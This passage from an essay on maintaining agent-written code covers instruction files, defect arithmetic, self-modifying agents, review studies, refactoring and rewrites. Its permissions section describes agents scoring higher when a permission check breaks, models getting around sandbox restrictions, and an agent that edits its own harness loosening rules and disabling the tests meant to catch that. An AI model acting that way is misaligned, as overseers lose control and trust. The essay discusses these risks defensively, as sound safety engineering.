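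Either way, instruction files go stale as the code changes. Xu and Wu describe a file in the repository of Supabase, a database company, that for 13 days listed an outdated version of a programming library used by the dashboard. Files in the same repository can also start to contradict each other. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that 42.2% of popular repositories with instruction files keep them in more than one format, typically for different agents. If a developer updates only one of them, two agents will work on the same code under different rules.

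Repositories with such files nevertheless seem to lose less quality after they adopt agents. In a separate sample of open-source projects, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at repositories whose first AI tool was an agent. Complexity rose by 53% in repositories without committed configuration and by 27% in those with some. Code warnings rose by 24% without configuration and by 14% with it, although the repositories with configuration added more new code.

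This doesn't show that the files caused the difference. Fewer than 4% of the configured repositories in that group had committed their first file before the month they adopted an agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that the true gap may be larger than the measured one, because some teams write a file in response to quality problems. But careful teams may also be more likely to write instructions, review strictly and pay for better models, which would exaggerate the files' effect. The size of the gap is also uncertain. The two complexity estimates differ by only 1.3 standard errors if we treat them as independent, though probably by somewhat more because they share a comparison group.

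*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that, in controlled tests, Gloaguen and others found that instruction files did not significantly improve success on benchmark tasks and raised costs by over 20%. A file could still help in ways that such tasks don't measure, such as by keeping new code consistent with the old. It makes sense to keep the file short and review it whenever a convention changes. It also helps to separate rules for the agent ("run the tests before you commit") from descriptions of the code ("we use print for messages"), because anyone can check the descriptions against the code.

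### Agents that edit their own harness

Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), and the team says nobody has a complete mental model of it. The developer Simon Willison noted in July 2026 that a version of Claude built into their chat program lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. People still review critical changes by hand, but the team increasingly relies on automated review for the product's outer layers. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. More rounds don't guarantee better code, because forcing revisions to working code can break it.

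Some agents change themselves as they work. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, describe the usual cycle. The agent attempts tasks, uses the results to propose a changed version of itself, and either adopts the new version or keeps the old one. A change may affect the agent's stored notes, skills and tools, the structure of its harness, or the model's parameters. Deeper changes influence more decisions and are harder to undo or to link to a particular effect.

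Noise is a serious problem for such a cycle. Suppose an agent tests each proposal with two runs on each of 50 tasks and adopts it if the score doesn't fall. At the noise level of the Qwen Code study, a proposal with no effect passes about half the time, and one that lowers the true resolve rate by 2 points passes about 28% of the time. The harness will therefore collect useless additions, each of which may lengthen the prompt, along with some slightly harmful ones. Qwen Code's rising token use and flat resolve rate closely resemble this pattern, but its developers had no such test, and the resemblance doesn't establish the cause.

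Picking the best of many proposals creates a different error. If an agent tries 20 equally good versions, the highest score will be, on average, about 4.6 points above the true rate by luck alone. Zhou and colleagues warn that an agent can seem to make general progress when it has only adapted to its test cases. They recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy, under the same conditions, on tasks not used to create or choose the update, and reporting regressions and costs alongside gains.

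The frozen copy is also useful for repairs, because a defect in the harness can make the agent worse at repairing that defect. In the fix arithmetic, b could rise from one round of repairs to the next. A team can avoid this by using an older version, known to be good, to make harness changes. Going back to that version is easy if everything the agent changed is under version control, but any notes or skills the agent saved elsewhere will stay in use after the code is reverted.

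### Permissions, sandboxes and logs

Some parts of a harness limit or monitor the agent rather than help it finish tasks. Permission checks determine which actions need a person's approval, a sandbox restricts which files and networks the agent can reach, and logs record what it did. The agent's task score can rise when one of these breaks. Suppose the office firm's harness prevents agents from opening the payroll folder, and an agent fails a task because the answer is in there. If a faulty update removes the check, the agent completes the task and the new version scores higher.

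Benchmark runs often don't exercise these controls. Xu and Wu, for example, approved all file edits automatically and gave Codex CLI unrestricted access, which is reasonable for a disposable test project. Ben Sghaier and colleagues concluded that changes to security code are among the safest, but they measured resolved tasks, tokens and tool calls. They could therefore show that security changes didn't make the agent less effective, but not that the security still worked.

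Reading the configuration isn't enough either. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined agent configuration in 3,171 repositories and separates claims that a scan can support from those that need evidence from a running system. A scan can show that a file gives an agent unrestricted use of the command line. To find out whether the harness enforces a restriction in the file, a team has to try to violate that restriction.

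Much of this testing needs no model and no statistics. A developer can replace the model with a script that requests forbidden actions, such as reading the payroll folder, writing outside the project or contacting an unapproved server, and confirm that the harness refuses each one. Because the script makes the same requests every time, a single failure is enough to block the release. A similar script can test the log by performing a known list of actions, including some in a session that crashes halfway, and comparing the list with what the harness recorded. The log should include the text that the harness sent to the model, which would have shown the missing reasoning in Claude Code's idle sessions.

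Tests with the real model are still necessary, because a model may get around a restriction in a way that no script covered. Sample size matters again in these tests. If 100 runs produce no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or up to 300 violations in 10,000 sessions.

In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, an engineering lead leaves style checks and many bug fixes to Claude but wants human experts to review security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. This division matters more once agents can edit their own harness. An agent that can do this shouldn't also be able to edit the permission rules, the scripts that test them or the log, because a single change could then loosen a rule and disable the test that would have caught it.

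## Deciding whether to continue, restructure or rewrite

Once a team has measured its codebase, four checks give it most of what it needs to decide whether to continue, restructure or rewrite. Their order matters. The old tests come first, because nobody can estimate b in a program whose failures go unnoticed. The estimate of b comes before the comparison of defects added and removed, because that comparison uses b. A team that maintains a harness can follow the same order, but it needs large samples of tasks in place of many of the tests.

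### Four checks before new work

The team runs all the project's tests, including the slow ones and those for modules that nobody plans to change. Any failing test of earlier behaviour is a bad sign, and the team should deal with it before adding a feature, since such failures accounted for most of the harm that Pan and colleagues measured. Sometimes the test needs correcting rather than the code, because the firm has changed a rule since the test was written.

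Passing tests can mislead if they check too little. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code. Nine of 30 merged fixes brought no significant gain on the main workload or made it worse. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. Such tests can still protect the program's earlier behavior, but they won't fail if someone undoes the fix. To find weak tests, a team can undo thirty recent fixes one at a time and see whether any test fails.

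*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) compared individual tests by four methods and found Claude's no weaker than people's. This is little evidence that a whole suite covers the right things, since a suite of excellent tests may still leave out the American personnel file.

Next, the team traces its fixes to estimate b, separately for agents and people over the same follow-up period, because a combined average can hide a problem. If people made 900 fixes with a b of 0.1 and agents made 100 with a b of 0.6, the overall figure is 0.15, which looks low but will climb as agents take over the work. An estimate is worrying if its upper limit is close to 1 or if it rises quarter after quarter. A low estimate can also mislead. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that AI-generated files receive significantly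 less maintenance than human-written ones, and that people do about 83% of it. The files may need less work, or nobody may have looked at them yet.

The trend in files touched per change comes third. A steady rise among changes of the same kind and size suggests that the structure is getting worse, but a faster pace of work can produce a rise on its own. Belady and Lehman fitted a second formula to the share of OS/360's modules that developers handled in each release:

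share handled = 0.037 + 0.0013R² + 0.008H

Here R is the release number and H is the number of modules handled per day. Raising H from 11 to 20 adds about seven percentage points to the share at any release. Belady and Lehman thought hurried teams made more errors and removed symptoms instead of causes. They also warned that the link between H and the share wasn't conclusive, since both come from the same count of modules. Agents speed up work, so a team should compare bug fixes only with bug fixes, and look at individual modules as well as the whole program.

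Finally, the team compares the defects its features add with the defects its fixes remove after allowing for b. A backlog that has grown for several months is a bad sign. But the backlog also grows when a company sets agents to search for old defects, even though the program is no worse, so it helps to record when each defect entered the code as well as when somebody reported it.

The readings point to different choices.

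| Reading | Choice |
|---|---|
| Old tests fail, or there are too few to tell | Repair or write tests before deciding anything else |
| Tests pass, b is well below 1, backlog is steady | Continue |
| b is well below 1, but the backlog grows | Slow down: fewer features, more fixes, more checking |
| Changes spread or cost more in an area that the team edits often | Restructure that area |
| b stays near or above 1 after the team has improved its checks | Freeze the program, and rebuild it if its behaviour is known well enough |

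Slowing down can mean a release with almost no new features, like the clean-up releases of OS/360. Belady and Lehman noted that restructuring is hard to motivate because it brings no direct short-term benefit.

### One codebase taken through the checks

The numbers in this example are invented. The office program has grown to 80,000 lines, and agents now write most of its changes. Six of its 2,400 tests fail. Two of them check a payment term that the firm no longer offers, so developers update those tests, and agents repair the code behind the other four.

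Tracing gives a b of 0.16 for agents' fixes. That figure counts only defects that got into the merged program. Test logs and review comments show that the firm's checks stopped another 24 defects per 100 fixes, so the agents introduced 0.4 defects per fix before checks. The tests caught a fifth of these, and reviewers caught half of the rest, which makes 60% in all. In general,

b after checks = b before checks × (1 − share caught)

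Over the past year, the average number of files touched by a bug fix has risen from two to five in the invoicing module and stayed at two elsewhere. The firm ships 100 features a month with an average of 0.5 defects each, and checks catch 30 of those 50 defects, so 20 get through. Its 30 fixes a month remove 30 defects and add about five. The backlog therefore shrinks by about five defects a month, so the firm continues with the existing code and plans to restructure invoicing.

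Then it buys more agent time, and both features and fixes double. The reviewers can't keep up and start approving changes without reading them. Only the tests still catch anything, so the share caught falls to 20% and b rises to 0.32. The table compares this with other outcomes.

| Situation | Features | Fixes | Share caught | b after checks | Fixes per original defect | Monthly change in backlog |
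|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 30 | 60% | 0.16 | 1.19 | −5 |
| Output doubles, review lapses | 200 | 60 | 20% | 0.32 | 1.47 | +39 |
| Output doubles, checks keep up | 200 | 60 | 60% | 0.16 | 1.19 | −10 |
| Features return to 100, review still lapsed | 100 | 60 | 20% | 0.32 | 1.47 | −1 |

The chain of follow-up fixes grows by only about a quarter, from 1.19 to 1.47 per defect, so a manager who watched b alone might not worry. But the backlog goes from shrinking to growing by 39 a month. About ten of those 39 come from the higher b and the rest from features that nobody checked properly, so restructuring invoicing would do little. The firm should hold features at 100 until its checks recover, which keeps the backlog roughly level.

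A more fragile program would leave less room for missed defects. If each agent fix introduced 1.5 defects before checks, catching 60% of them would leave b at 0.6, but catching 20% would leave it at 1.2, which is past break-even. The firm would have to catch a third of the defects just to break even.

The arithmetic relies on two assumptions that are unlikely to hold exactly: checks catch the same share of defects in features and fixes, and a rejected fix has no defects when it is resubmitted.

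### What gets past the tests

The example assumes that reviewers catch half of what the tests miss, and it matters whether real reviewers, human or AI, can do that. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for SWE-Bench Verified. METR did not tell them who had written each one. The maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had once merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR scaled the results by that figure to allow for reviewers' inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have merged only about half of the agents' changes that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the scaled merge rate was 24 percentage points below the scaled test score.

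The maintainers could give three main reasons for these rejections: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Breaking other code adds to b, but a failed repair doesn't, and poor quality may only make the next change harder.

METR didn't let the agents respond to feedback, as a human contributor would, and doesn't take the result as a limit on what they can do. The models were also old, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) suggests that newer models still fall short on harder work. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and the criteria for an acceptable change. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These aren't merge rates but weighted scores, with zero for any solution that fails an essential criterion. Cognition also sells its own coding agent. One kind of criterion is especially relevant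 to repairs. It checks whether an agent told about a bug in one place also finds and fixes the same bug in a similar place nearby.

People may not have time to catch such omissions. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Many teams therefore add an AI reviewer. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong, most of them identified by a stricter set of tests. Each model could run code and reviewed every change at three levels of effort.

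The AI reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes. At the office firm, where the tests leave b at 0.32, an AI reviewer with those rates would lower it to between about 0.15 and 0.25. At best, it would do as well as the reviewers who had caught half. The most careful setting, Opus 5.5 at high effort, cost 12 cents per review and wrongly rejected two of the 35 correct changes. Haiku 5.5 at low effort, which accepted 78% of the wrong changes, cost a quarter of a cent per review.

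The true catch rate could be higher. A model classified 32 of the 55 wrong changes as cases where the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Opus also remembered many of the official fixes from its training. Reviews in which that memory seemed decisive accepted 71% of the wrong changes, against 46% for the others. Opus wouldn't have such memories of a private codebase, but the gap may instead exist because harder changes prompted more of them. Two of the three researchers work for a company that uses AI review in its own harness.

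### What agents achieve when they restructure

Restructuring, also called refactoring, is a long-standing remedy for rising complexity, and agents do a lot of it. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined open-source Java projects and found that 26.1% of agents' commits explicitly aimed at restructuring. Class size and complexity improved by small but statistically significant amounts. Gains in Python were uneven, and *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) found that agents' changes improved a given quality attribute in 22.5% of cases on average. Both studies used the AIDev collection, so their agents date from 2025. Both also measured code structure, and better structural scores have been poor predictors of fewer defects.

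A more useful test would repeat the same task before and after a restructuring. Edwards-Alexander did this in *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026), on an agent-written application of about 150,000 lines. All its code for reading and writing the database was in one file of 17,155 lines. An agent restructured this file in steps. After each step, a fresh agent attempted the same small feature, and Edwards-Alexander then discarded that attempt.

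The text the agent had to read for the feature fell by 83%, from 159,564 tokens to 27,360. The total amount of code hardly changed, and neither did the amount the agent wrote. Extracting duplicated code early on reduced the reading by almost nothing. Most of the reduction came when the agent split the code into files by subject, so that later agents could find the right file and ignore the others. The last step alone cut it from 107,205 tokens to 27,360.

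The whole exercise, including the design of the experiment, used at most five million tokens. If every token cost the same, saving about 132,000 tokens per change would make up for that after at most 38 similar changes. Whether and how soon that happens depends on how often the module is edited. But this is one feature in one application, with token counts estimated from the agents' own reports. The change took no less time after the restructuring (454 seconds, against 342 before), and Edwards-Alexander didn't measure whether agents made fewer mistakes. Changes that use fewer tokens are not necessarily safer, although an agent that reads less irrelevant code may make fewer mistakes.

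The agent was a poor judge of what to restructure. The project's harness already included instructions to refactor as the agent worked, but the file had still grown to 17,155 lines. Instructions to write cleaner code similarly failed to slow the decline in longer experiments. The agent needed a detailed request that named the file, and it skipped the most valuable step on its first pass.

Restructuring can also remove code that the program needs. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) warns that old systems often contain ugly code, such as delays or apparently redundant checks, that deals with rare and undocumented problems. An agent may remove it while tidying and still pass every test. The paper argues from examples and doesn't measure how often this happens.

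### Whether cheap code changes Lehman's rule

Under Belady and Lehman's first law, people keep changing a program until it becomes cheaper to freeze and recreate it. Agents have made recreating at least some programs much cheaper. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, models must rebuild programs without seeing their code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and the new version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

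The conditions were favourable because the model could run the original program without limit, which made it an exact specification, and Epoch AI also supplied documentation and sample tests. The original code may also have been in the model's training data, though models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised. Even so, the best model solved only 56% of the tasks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

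A much larger case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Bun consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, and that its co-founder, Jarred Sumner, estimated a small team would need a year to rewrite it. To fix its stability problems, Sumner used Claude to move it to Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors, in less than two weeks. Anthropic reports that the new version had a million lines and passed the whole existing test suite before the merge. Nineteen regressions surfaced afterwards, and all have since been fixed. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic owns Bun.

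Nineteen is few for a change of that size, but Bun had unusually good protection. According to the account that Willison (2026) quotes, its tests contained a million checks and didn't depend on the program's language, so they could run on both versions. In another port that Willison describes, agents moved 25,000 lines of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust in two weeks. The developer could compare the two versions' output byte by byte, and he found no regressions. Few business programs have either safeguard.

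Treude describes two cases in which agents rebuilt existing code. In the first, a company replaced 86 linked services, about half a million lines, with a single program that agents wrote. It discarded the first set of tests that agents generated because they checked nothing. The old code served as the specification, so its bugs became part of the specification. In the second, a researcher deleted a 239-line module and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from written records of its purpose and behaviour. All three versions passed the 37 evaluations, but the records ran to 805 lines, more than three times the length of the module, and somebody has to keep them up to date. Treude concludes that neither case shows that repeated rebuilding is safe or cheaper than maintenance.

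As an invented example, suppose a rewrite takes 100 weeks of work: 50 to write the code, 30 to check it, and 20 to move the data and the systems that depend on it. If agents cut the writing to one week, the total falls to 51. A firm that expects to spend 70 weeks maintaining the old program should now replace it, whereas before it should have kept it. But agents also reduce maintenance work, and if they cut those 70 weeks to 40, the firm should still keep the old program. Lehman's rule still works as a comparison of the work each option takes, but agents change both sides of it, and checking now makes up most of the work of a rewrite.

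The comparison also leaves out undocumented behavior. In Treude's example, developers responded to an incident by adding a safeguard that retries failed transactions, but they didn't document or test it. A rebuilt program would pass its tests but lack the safeguard. The date function in the office program has the same problem, because no document records that the American file puts the month first. An agent that rebuilt the program from its documents would very likely reintroduce the open logins.

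Rebuilding also doesn't lower b if weak checks made it high. The firm in the illustration would keep merging changes that nobody reads into the new program, and defects would build up again. A rebuild makes the most sense when b stays high despite good checks and the old version can run beside the new one so that developers can compare their output.

### Cleaner structure or preserved behaviour

The evidence supports two different priorities for what a team should work on next. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents should concentrate on preserving earlier behaviour. Edwards-Alexander's experiment supports making the code's structure cleaner, as does CodeScene's *Unhealthy code is burning your token usage*, which reports that agents use up to 50% more tokens on code that the company's own tool rates as unhealthy.

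These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Pan and colleagues measured whether changes worked, mostly in programs small enough for an agent to read in full. So far, the case for good structure rests on the cost of changes in larger files. Preserving behaviour deserves priority when tests are thin, when agents work unsupervised, or when a wrong result can go unnoticed for weeks, as with the logins. The same is true for a module that people rarely change but depend on heavily, because restructuring it costs money and risks breaking something for little return.

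Restructuring code is worth the effort when the tests are already good, the team changes the same area every week, and agents have to read far more code than they need. The invoicing module fits this description because fixes to it now touch five files instead of two. Within months, rewriting it into smaller files would probably save more work than it took.

If a module needs both tests and restructuring, the tests should come first. Without them, an agent that restructures the module can't tell what it broke, and the team can't tell whether b fell afterwards.
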